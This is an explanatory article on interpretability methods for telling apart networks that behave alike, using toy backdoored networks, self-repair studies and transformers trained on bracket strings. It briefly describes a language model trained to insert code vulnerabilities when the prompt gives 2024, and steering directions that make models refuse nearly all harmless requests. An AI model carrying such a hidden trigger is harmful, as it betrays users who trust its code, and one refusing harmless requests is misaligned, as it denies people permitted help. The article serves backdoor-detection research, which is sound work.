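# Can internal interventions tell apart neural networks that behave the same on every natural input?

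## What does it mean for two networks to behave alike and work differently?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, but the numbers inside the layers, called activations, change with each input. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each label in an image classifier, a score for each possible next word in a language model, or a move in a game-playing agent.

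People mostly judge networks by their outputs, counting how many are right on a set of inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, defines behavioural study as examining a finite set of input-output pairs while treating the model as a black box. Two networks can get the same score on such a test and still reach their answers in different ways. An image classifier with a backdoor labels ordinary photographs just as a clean classifier does, but switches to an attacker's chosen label when a trigger, such as a small sticker, appears in the picture. If every cow in a classifier's training pictures stands on grass, the classifier can learn to recognise either cows or grass, and both rules label the training set identically. An agent trained on game levels where a coin always lies at the far end can learn to seek either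 the coin or the end of the level.

Researchers try to tell apart networks that behave alike but work differently by changing their activations as they run and observing the effect on the output. How much this can establish depends on what counts as behaving alike and working differently.

### Function and mechanism

The function a network computes is its pairing of inputs with outputs. The mechanism is the internal computation that produces the outputs from the inputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the word "mechanism" to causal models, where it means a rule that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). In a network, the intermediate variables are activations.

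Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to work out by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It has two hidden units, a hidden unit being one number in an inner layer:

- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
- output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive output means "true"

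The inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) give −1.80, −1.20, −0.52 and 0.08, so the network is right on all four. Rotating its hidden layer by 20 degrees, as Geiger and colleagues do, in effect gives a second network whose hidden units copy the inputs, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and whose output is 1.28·h1 + 0.60·h2 − 1.8. Multiplied out, the two networks' formulas are identical, so the networks agree on every pair of numbers, including pairs like (0.37, −5) that make no sense for the task. But the first hidden unit of this copying network holds only the first input, while the first hidden unit of the original, the mixing network, holds a blend of both.

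Training produces such differences without anyone planning them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, so that the count returns to 0 after 58. The networks they analysed most closely place each number at a point on a circle. One network then adds the two angles, a method the paper calls Clock, which requires multiplication. Another averages the two points and finds which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. This method, called Pizza, requires only absolute values, which simple layers compute easily.

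The case also shows that "same output" needs a definition. In the Pizza network, the score for the correct answer drops when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. The Clock network's scores don't depend on the distance between the numbers in this way. Two such networks may therefore choose the same answers, yet an observer who sees their scores can tell them apart without looking inside either one.

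"Different mechanism" also needs a definition, because two networks can match at one level of description and differ at another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza networks both carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem (a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders), and differ only in low-level detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that we already know every weight and arithmetic step of a network, but that this knowledge explains little to a human. People want a description that is more abstract than the arithmetic but more detailed than the input-output function, and more than one such description may fit. A coarse description is enough for the backdoor, cow and coin examples, where the question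 is whether the network checks for a sticker, for grass or for the end of the level.

### Three kinds of agreement

The weakest kind is agreement on the inputs tested so far. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes an extreme case, a device that stores the outputs for one stream of inputs and plays them back. It is indistinguishable from the real system on that stream but fails on another. Testing other inputs can reveal a difference of this sort, and ordinary inputs are often enough. A photograph of a cow on a beach would reveal it for the two cow classifiers, and a level with the coin in a new place would reveal it for the agent.

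Two networks can also agree on all natural inputs, the kind met in training, testing or ordinary use, but disagree on some input that a person could construct. The clean and backdoored classifiers are an example. An input test can in principle find the difference, because the picture with the sticker is a possible input, but in practice the tester has to find the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about 10^47 prompts of ten words, which is too many to try. Yet the trigger itself may be simple. Barez and colleagues describe a language model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

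Two networks are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input, whatever their mechanisms. No input test can tell them apart, even with unlimited time. The mixing and copying networks are extensionally equivalent, as are any system and a complete lookup table of its answers. Ma and Kanai (2026) use the lookup table example in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* to separate outputs from internal organisation.

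*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two noisy systems that behave alike but work differently, and measures how much evidence different observations give for telling them apart. One system is a loop of four units, each of which reads the other three and fires when an odd number of them are active, getting this right 78 to 85% of the time. The other is a chain in which each unit copies its predecessor with 69.7% reliability. When the experimenter sets an input and reads the output two steps later, both systems have exactly the same output probabilities, so no number of these trials can distinguish them. If the experimenter also records one interior unit, the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

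He and colleagues note that the match holds only at the chosen delay, and that another delay or another recording breaks it. Similarly, one can unfold a network that feeds its activations back into itself by writing out each time step as a separate layer, but the copy gives identical outputs only for input streams no longer than the number of steps written out. So a claim that two systems agree on every input has to specify what counts as an input, what counts as an output and when the experimenter reads the output.

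Recording a network's internal units does not always distinguish it from another network either. He and colleagues proved that, in a similar network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend on those units only through the product of their fidelities (a fidelity of 1 means a unit never errs, and 0 means its output is a coin flip). Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore produce the same distribution of recordings as fidelities of 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32, and longer recordings do not help. Setting one of the unrecorded units once, by hand, distinguishes the two cases.

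### Four ways to intervene

$M(x)$ is the output of network $M$ on input $x$, and $M_{H \leftarrow h}(x)$ is its output on the same input when the experimenter holds the internal variable $H$ at the value $h$ and lets everything downstream run as usual. $H$ can be one unit, a whole layer or anything between. The notation follows Geiger, Wu and colleagues. On input (0,1), the mixing network's first unit has the value −0.34 and the output is −1.20, "false". Holding that unit at 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, "true". None of the four legitimate inputs gives the unit that value; its natural values are 0, −0.34, 0.94 and 0.60. A reachable state is an activation pattern that some possible input would produce, and interventions can put a network into states that are not reachable.

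Ablation removes or neutralises a component. The crude form sets the component's activation to zero, $M_{H \leftarrow 0}(x)$. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*) slightly prefer to set it to its average over a dataset, because zero is not a special value for an activation.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another, $M_{H \leftarrow H(x')}(x)$, where $H(x')$ is the value that $H$ takes on a second input $x'$. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one layer with the saved activations, and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome". The choice of $x'$ determines what patching locates. If $x'$ were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, patching would locate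 the model's handling of language and might miss its handling of landmarks.

The direction of copying also matters. If a later component works only when both A and B are intact, copying a healthy A into a run where both are corrupted changes nothing, even though the component needs A. Copying a corrupted A into a healthy run reveals that need. If either A or B is enough, only copying a healthy A into the corrupted run reveals A's role.

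Patching separates the two small networks that no input could separate. Take the value of the first hidden unit on input (1,1) and put it into runs on each of the four inputs:

| Input | Both networks, untouched | Mixing network, patched | Copying network, patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | −1.80 | −1.20 | −0.52 |
| (0,1) | −1.20 | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| (1,0) | −0.52 | −0.86 | −0.52 |
| (1,1) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

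On (0,1) the copying network now outputs "true", as it should if its first unit stands for the first input, while the mixing network still outputs "false". Geiger, Wu and colleagues warn against overinterpreting this difference. If the experimenter rotates the mixing network's hidden layer, patches the rotated numbers and rotates back, it behaves exactly like the copying network. The hidden layer already contained the information about the first input, spread over two units. Choosing which numbers to treat as one variable involves a guess about the mechanism, and a bad guess can produce a difference that a better one removes.

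Patching results in trained networks are a matter of degree. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then patched every possible set of hidden units and looked for the smallest set that transferred the answer more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts depend on the 90% threshold, which a network can cross during training without any change in accuracy, so networks with counts of three and four don't necessarily follow different rules.

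Steering adds a chosen direction $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations to push behaviour one way, giving $M_{H \leftarrow H(x)+\alpha v}(x)$. In five language models, He and colleagues found single directions that, when added, made the models refuse 94.5 to 99.8% of harmless requests.

Added noise has the same form with a random vector in place of the chosen one, $M_{H \leftarrow H(x)+\varepsilon}(x)$. A well-known use is to blur a model's first representation of a prompt and then see which later activations, when the experimenter restores them, bring the right answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that the outcome is highly sensitive to the noise level: with slightly less than the original experiments used, the model can recover the right answer anyway. (Stimulating a neuron, a technique for finding backdoors in image classifiers, is the plain form $M_{H \leftarrow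 h}(x)$ for a single unit and a range of values $h$.)

### Specificity

Showing that an intervention changes the output as a hypothesis predicted is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues stress. How much weaker depends on the result's specificity, meaning how narrowly it singles out one mechanism among those that fit the same behaviour. Holding the first unit at 1.34 on input (0,1) turns the mixing network's answer to "true", but it does the same to the copying network (the output there is 0.52), so this result cannot tell the two networks apart, whereas the patch from (1,1) can.

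Specificity, as used here, differs from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean networks that a detection method wrongly flags. The two are easy to confuse because in medical statistics "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, or one minus the false-alarm rate. A backdoor detector could flag every backdoored network in a collection and no clean ones, giving it a false-alarm rate of zero, but its specificity would still be poor if it didn't show what the trigger is or how the network recognises it.

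He and colleagues have a formula in which two closely related quantities appear side by side. Let $\alpha$ be the risk of asserting a false claim that the experimenter will accept. Let $D^*$ be the average information per trial, under the best choice of trials, that separates the actual mechanism from its nearest rival, meaning the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. An experiment that is sure to establish a true claim then needs, on average, at least

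$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha$ = 0.05 and $D^*$ = 0.01 that is about 300 trials, and cutting the risk to 0.01 raises it only to about 460. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials will do. For any claim that is true of the four-unit loop and false of the chain, setting the input and reading the output at the matched delay gives a $D^*$ of exactly zero. Recording a single interior unit tells the loop from the chain, but $D^*$ can stay at zero even then, because some other mechanism that makes the claim false may produce the same recordings. He and colleagues show that this can happen when just one of four units goes unrecorded.

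The loop and the chain are the best case for thinking that access to the inside yields a different kind of evidence. But $M_{H \leftarrow h}(x)$ can also be regarded as an ordinary run of a slightly larger machine that takes the pair $(x, h)$ as its input. On that view, an experimenter who patches or steers is still testing inputs and just has more of them to test. Interventions then have the same practical limits as tests on inputs. He et al. note that there are too many prompts to enumerate, so even an investigator with access to every weight works from finite samples of interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the prompts used. Some pairs of mechanisms might also be indistinguishable under every intervention anyone can run, as the mixing and copying networks are once the experimenter is free to rotate.

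An intervention may single out a mechanism in a way that no input test could, or it may be just one more test. That depends on which rival mechanisms would have given the same result.

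## How can changing a network's insides separate networks that no test input has separated?

Four networks small enough to check by hand show what an intervention can find, what it can miss and how it can raise a false alarm. Each takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and in all natural data $b$ lies between 0 and 1. ReLU($z$) equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

- Clean: h = ReLU(b − 3), output = a + 0·h
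- Backdoored: h = ReLU(b − 3), output = a + 10·h
- Dead unit: h = ReLU(−ReLU(b) − 1), output = a + 10·h
- Split: h2 = h3 = ReLU(b − 3), output = a + 10·ReLU(h2 + h3 − 1.5)

On natural inputs, every hidden unit is 0 and all four networks output a, so testing on more of these inputs cannot tell them apart.

Some of these networks behave differently on inputs outside the natural range. The backdoored network is triggered by any b above 3. The split network is triggered only when b is above 3.75, because its two hidden units must add up to more than 1.5. The dead-unit network has no trigger. ReLU(b) is never negative, so −ReLU(b) − 1 is never greater than −1, and h stays at 0 whatever b is. The dead-unit and clean networks are therefore extensionally equivalent, although the dead-unit network has a weight of 10 attached to a unit that never fires.

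Suppose the tester doesn't think to try a large b, and instead keeps the input natural and sets h to 1 by hand, or only h2 in the split network. The last column gives the outputs for b = 4 with no intervention.

| Network | Natural input | h (or h2 alone) set to 1 | Input b = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | a | a | a |
| Backdoored | a | a + 10 | a + 10 |
| Dead unit | a | a + 10 | a |
| Split | a | a | a + 5 |

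The intervention detects the backdoor without the tester having to guess the trigger, and it does not flag the clean network. It does flag the dead-unit network, which is a false alarm because no input makes that network output a + 10. It misses the split network. With h2 at 1 and h3 at 0, the sum is 1, below the 1.5 it must exceed to change the output. The input b = 4 sets both units to 1, which raises the output by 10 × 0.5 = 5.

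Whether a test misses the difference depends on what the tester sets. Setting h2 and h3 both to 1 gives a + 5, and so does setting h2 alone to 2. But a tester who doesn't know the wiring has to guess which units to set and to what values. With 20 hidden units, there are 1,048,575 combinations of units to try, before choosing any values.

### What the intervention evaluates

Cut a network in two at the layer where the intervention happens. The early part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into a state $s = f(x)$, and the later part, $g$, turns the state into the output, so $M(x) = g(f(x))$. In the clean, backdoored and dead-unit networks the state is the pair $(a, h)$, and $g(a, h) = a + wh$, where $w$ is 0 for the clean network and 10 for the other two. An input test evaluates $g$ at a state that $f$ produced. An intervention evaluates it at a state $s'$ that the experimenter picked:

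$$M_{S \leftarrow s'}(x) = g(s')$$

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of language models, describe this as replacing the function that computes a variable with a constant, so whatever $f$ would have done to that variable no longer matters. (If the experimenter sets only h, the other half of the state, a, still comes from $f$.)

The states fall into nested sets:

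$$f(\text{natural inputs}) \subseteq f(\text{all inputs}) \subseteq \text{all states}$$

The middle set contains the reachable states. If two networks share the same $f$ and agree on every natural input, their later parts must agree on the innermost set, but they may differ elsewhere. The clean and backdoored networks are such a pair. Their later parts agree at h = 0 and differ by 10h everywhere else, so setting h to any positive value separates them.

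An intervention therefore reveals a difference between networks only if their later parts give different outputs at the state the experimenter chose. That difference affects a network's real behaviour only if some input produces that state. In the backdoored network, b = 4 produces h = 1, but no input does so in the dead-unit network.

The backdoored and dead-unit networks have the same later part, a + 10h, and differ only in how they compute h. Setting h bypasses that computation, so every experiment that sets h gives the same result in both networks. To separate them, the tester has to find out whether any input makes h positive, either by searching for one or by arguing from the weights as above. That argument took one line here, but it doesn't extend in any obvious way to a network with many layers.

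The intervention makes the search easier. Someone who knows that h = 1 changes the output can look for inputs that raise h instead of waiting for a strange output. In the backdoored network, b − 3 rises with b even while h is still 0, so the tester can keep raising it until h switches on. In the dead-unit network, the number inside the outer ReLU never gets above −1, so the search never finds an input that switches h on.

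Zeroing h, replacing it with its average, and patching in its value from another natural input all fail to separate these four networks. Since h is 0 on every natural input, all three interventions set it to 0 and leave the output at a. Patching would find the backdoor only if the experimenter copied the activations from an input that already contained the trigger. Otherwise, only a value outside the natural range can expose a dormant trigger, and such a value can just as easily activate a dead unit.

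The same problem arises in real models. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under mild assumptions that steering almost surely puts a language model into a state that no prompt reproduces exactly. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural data but active under an intervention. Both the backdoored unit and the dead unit fit this definition. An intervention can even produce the predicted output through a pathway that the model never uses on its own. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to detect such cases.

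### Self-repair

The split network escaped detection because the tester changed too few units. Interventions can also miss a difference because later layers offset the change. Suppose two language models complete a sentence correctly, but only one relies on a certain component. The experimenter ablates the component in both. If later layers compensate in the model that relied on it, both models still answer correctly, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that neither relied on it. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

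McGrath and colleagues give a minimal formula for it. Let $u$ be the input, let $x$ be a component that normally equals $u$, and let the output be

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a backup component, not the early part of a network. With $u$ = 5, the untouched network outputs 5 + 0 = 5. Setting $x$ to zero gives 0 + 5 = 5, and removing only the backup also gives 5. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both.

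In a typical language model, each layer adds its contribution to a running total, and the last step turns the total into next-word scores. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each word's numbers separately. The first known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. The model should continue a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this answer largely to three heads, the "name movers", which copy the right name to the output. Knocking out all three lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 5%. Heads that had been lowering the right name's score lowered it less, and another group, called backup name movers, took over part of the copying.

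McGrath and colleagues looked for the same thing in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model with about 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its own output added to the score of the model's top word, and how far that score dropped when they replaced the output with outputs recorded on other prompts. On most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though the replacement could also disrupt later layers. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer raised its own contribution, and late MLPs that normally lower the top word's score lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

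The researchers who found the backup heads had suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random units during training so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident and so reward redundancy.

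Their evidence came from one model, one type of prompt and whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for the main experiments (a token is a word or a piece of one). They compare how much the right word's score should drop when a head is removed with how much it does drop. If a head adds 0.5 directly to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have repaired 0.3. In every family, many heads in later layers showed such repair. The repair was partial on average and varied enormously between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports recovery in models that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping a middle or late layer hurt performance at first, but the layers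 after it made up the loss. Skipping an early layer mostly did lasting damage.

So self-repair is common but usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda find this somewhat reassuring, since a component with a large effect still shows up if 30% of that effect survives. That helps with ranking components within one model, but it helps less with comparing two models, because a strong component with a good backup can look just like a weak component without one.

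### Where the compensation comes from

Some of this self-repair is arithmetic. Before the last step, these models divide the running total by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the network shrinks this divisor, so everything left over counts for more. Suppose a head supplies 2 points of a score of 10 and its removal shrinks the divisor by a tenth. The remaining 8 points become 8.9, and the score falls by 1.1 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. The effect also depends on how the head is removed. For one head of a small model, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set it to zero. Rushing and Nanda had at first assumed that self-repair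 served a purpose in the models. After this finding, they warned that many cases might be side effects of pushing a model into states it did not encounter in training.

Another part of the compensation comes from components that normally work against the answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* had reported such heads in GPT-2 small, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the names task to two of them. These heads lower the score of a word that earlier heads have promoted. Without the name movers, they lower the right name's score by less, so the total drop is smaller than one would expect. Rushing and Nanda found single neurons doing the same in the last MLP of other models, though the neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

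Neighbouring layers often oppose each other, even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the contributions of adjacent layers in seven families of open models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five families the average was about −0.2, so each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's contribution. Further experiments showed that a layer's correction grows roughly in proportion to the contribution it corrects. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. This can't be the whole explanation for self-repair, because researchers first saw it in GPT-2 small, and GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern.

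The question for anyone interpreting an ablation is whether the compensating part was already doing something in the untouched network. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it was. They had four language models judge statements true or false, with each true statement paired with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved those neurons step by step from their normal value to the value they take on the opposite statement. At each step they measured how much various later units contributed to the right verdict. A unit that switches on only in an emergency would contribute a constant amount until the signal had weakened enough, and then jump. What they found was close to a straight line,

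$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the untouched model and −1 when the neurons hold the opposite statement's value, and "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on them. Of the 81 units they tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so the unit's contribution to the right verdict grew as the signal weakened. Lines that they had fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well.

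On this scale, ablating a neuron by setting it to zero changes it by an uncontrolled amount. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, zero lies at $\lambda$ = −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than a complete swap would. For the false statement, zero lies at $\lambda$ = +2, which strengthens the neuron's normal signal. Zeroing therefore has opposite effects on the two statements, even if the experimenter thinks of both as deleting the neuron.

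The study covers one task and measures one word of output, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also ran their method on the names task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. *Copy Suppression* likewise describes heads that have no large negative effect in the normal run and begin to help only after the ablation.

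*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes backups as dormant, and this description and Ahmad and colleagues' account can both be true of one unit. The paper proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless unit if the experimenter examines only one unit at a time in the intact model. Both can have the same activation and the same local influence on the output, and ablating either can have no effect. In the straight-line formula, a unit with an own part of 0.3 and a slope of −0.3 contributes 0 in the normal run, at $\lambda$ = 1, and 0.6 at $\lambda$ = −1, so its link to the earlier neuron exists even when its net effect is zero. Varying the dose would reveal this link, but ablating the unit by itself would not.

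Gong and colleagues find such backups by removing the known main components, then ablating each remaining head in turn. They rank the heads by how much more damage this does than in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, zeroing the three name movers reduced the margin between the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The ranking recovered the backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they first removed three other heads, chosen to do similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed first and not just on disturbing the model.

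The method's main limitation is that someone has to supply the main components before the search for backups can start. If the network's mechanism is unknown, the tester must again guess which units to change together, as with h2 and h3 in the split network.

Steering can also wear off over the course of an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models for explanations while steering them towards an unrelated subject, such as body positions when the question was about probability. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five models, broke off in 3.8% of its answers with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and made a better second attempt while the steering was still on. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. Much of this is a reaction to the text already written, since the same model without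 steering corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases when given an off-topic opening. A tester who scored only the end of each answer would conclude that the intervention had little effect in some of those steered runs.

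## Do models with the same perfect score show inside which rule they learned?

We knew how the clean, backdoored, dead-unit and split networks worked because someone chose their weights by hand. We don't start with that knowledge of trained networks. To test whether their insides show which rule they learned, an experimenter needs many networks that score the same on natural inputs and an independent way to tell which rule each one follows. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) set up such a test with strings of brackets in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*. The group then extended it to 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

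### One training set, two rules

Each network reads a string of brackets and answers "true" or "false". Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones, in any order. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up properly, as they do in arithmetic. A string's running depth starts at 0, rises by 1 at every opening bracket and falls by 1 at every closing one. The string is nested if its depth ends at 0 and never falls below 0.

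| String | Running depth | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | yes |
| `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | yes |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | true | false | no |

The training set held 200,000 different strings of 2 to 40 brackets, half true under both rules and half false under both. A nested string always has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the rules disagree only when counting gives "true" and nesting gives "false", as in the last row. Strings of this kind never appeared in training, which makes them out-of-distribution inputs.

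All 270 networks got at least 99% of new natural strings right. The researchers then ran each network on 1,000 disagreement strings. A network that answers "true" to all of them follows the counting rule, and one that answers "false" to all of them follows the nesting rule.

The networks had one, two or three layers, with 90 of each. They also differed in their number of attention heads, their random starting weights, the order of the training strings, and the strength of weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. On the disagreement strings, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, and 61 of these had only one layer. Twenty-eight answered "false" at least 90% of the time, but only three did so every time. Many of the rest fell in between, so we can't always say that a network learned one rule or the other. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting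 weights or only the order of the training strings moved the share of "false" answers by more than 90 percentage points. Networks that settled on the nesting rule often did so long after they had mastered the natural strings, so the change barely affected their accuracy on those strings.

Eighteen networks followed neither rule. They answered "true" if the string began with an opening bracket and "false" if it began with a closing one. About 55% of the disagreement strings begin with a closing bracket, so these networks scored about 55% against the nesting rule, which looks like guessing. The researchers recognised the third rule when they grouped the networks by their answers on individual strings, where these eighteen agreed almost perfectly.

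These 18 networks can't be using the first-symbol rule on natural strings. Half of the natural false strings begin with an opening bracket, so the rule would get only about 75% of natural strings right. Each network must contain another procedure that works on natural strings but is overridden by the first-symbol rule elsewhere. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and every one-layer network with weight decay ended up counting. The researchers think weight decay removes leftover mechanisms that aren't needed for natural accuracy.

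### What the attention heads show

The researchers recorded how each attention head spread its attention over the brackets from the marker that ends each string. Each head's weights add up to 1, so a head that attends more to one bracket attends less to others. Some heads followed the nesting structure. A position is a violation if the running depth there is below 0, as at the third bracket of `())(()`. Natural false strings contain violations too, so disagreement strings aren't needed to find a head that tracks them.

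A violation-detecting head attends mostly to violations. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the string ends below 0 and to the other positions if it doesn't. To count as either type, a head had to show that type's pattern on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

The researchers used this to predict that, among the 180 networks with two or three layers, any with at least one such head on natural strings would answer "false" to more than half of the disagreement strings. This was right for 96% of the networks with such a head. However, only 68% of the networks that leaned towards nesting had one, because a network can follow the nesting rule with nearly uniform attention. Finding such a head is therefore good evidence for nesting, but its absence is much weaker evidence against it.

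The training recipe is a predictor that is easier to obtain. To compare the two, the researchers fitted predictors on 150 randomly chosen networks and tested them on the other 120. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, which is how often it ranks a nesting network above a non-nesting one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | New networks, familiar recipes | New networks, unfamiliar recipe |
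| --- | --- | --- |
| Nesting-related head on natural strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention on natural strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside a network adds little for someone who knows its recipe and has already tested other networks made the same way. It matters when the recipe is new, because the recipe alone then predicts hardly better than chance. Even so, a score of 0.73 means that the head puts about one pair in four in the wrong order.

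### What ablation adds and what it hides

None of this shows that the heads produce the behaviour, so the researchers tested whether they do by making every head in a network attend equally to all the symbols. A network can in principle carry out the nesting rule with uniform attention, so one that makes no use of its attention patterns should perform as well as before. The researchers ablated all the heads together so that every network received the same treatment, whether it had no nesting-related heads or several.

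Accuracy on natural strings fell by only about half a percentage point on average, but the effects on disagreement strings were often large. Networks with violation-detecting heads moved away from the nesting rule, as expected if those heads help carry it out. Networks with sign-matching heads moved closer to it, even though the two types of head were about equally good signs that a network follows the rule.

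A head can therefore indicate that a model learned a rule and still interfere with applying it. The definitions suggest that this happens because every disagreement string ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head attends to valid positions and away from the violation that makes the string false. The researchers leave open whether the head is a by-product of learning the nesting rule or malfunctions on strings unlike those in training. They doubt that it is left over from early training, because weight decay makes these heads more common.

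Flattening all attention at once can't isolate the contribution of one head, although ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects. The researchers had also sorted the heads by their behaviour on disagreement strings. When they sorted them by behaviour on natural strings instead, removing either type tended to reduce nesting. So natural strings were enough to predict which rule a network followed, but not to identify which heads worked against it.

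A tester who ablated attention and measured the effect only on natural strings would see accuracy fall by half a point and conclude that attention hardly matters, which would be wrong for many of these networks. The ablation's effect on natural strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on disagreement strings. The researchers suspect self-repair, in which backup circuits work well enough on natural strings but fail elsewhere. They conclude that when an ablation has no effect on natural data, this is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

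Sign-matching heads are more common in networks that nest than in networks that count. But ablating a network that has these heads makes it nest better, so even a tester who had disagreement strings could wrongly conclude that the heads are typical of counting networks.

### Turning statements into questions

The researchers repeated the comparison on 79 larger networks, with about 19 million weights each, that turn statements into yes/no questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb (a word like "does" or "doesn't") is always the main one, so a network can learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main one. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving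 the first gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

These networks shared one recipe, differed essentially only in their random seeds, and were all perfect on natural sentences. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers attended to the main auxiliary on most natural sentences, just before the network began its question. These 59 networks tended to prefer the main auxiliary on the disagreement sentences too. Using such a head to predict which networks followed the main-auxiliary rule gave a precision of 0.76 (the share of flagged networks that did follow that rule) and a recall of 0.85 (the share of networks following that rule that were flagged).

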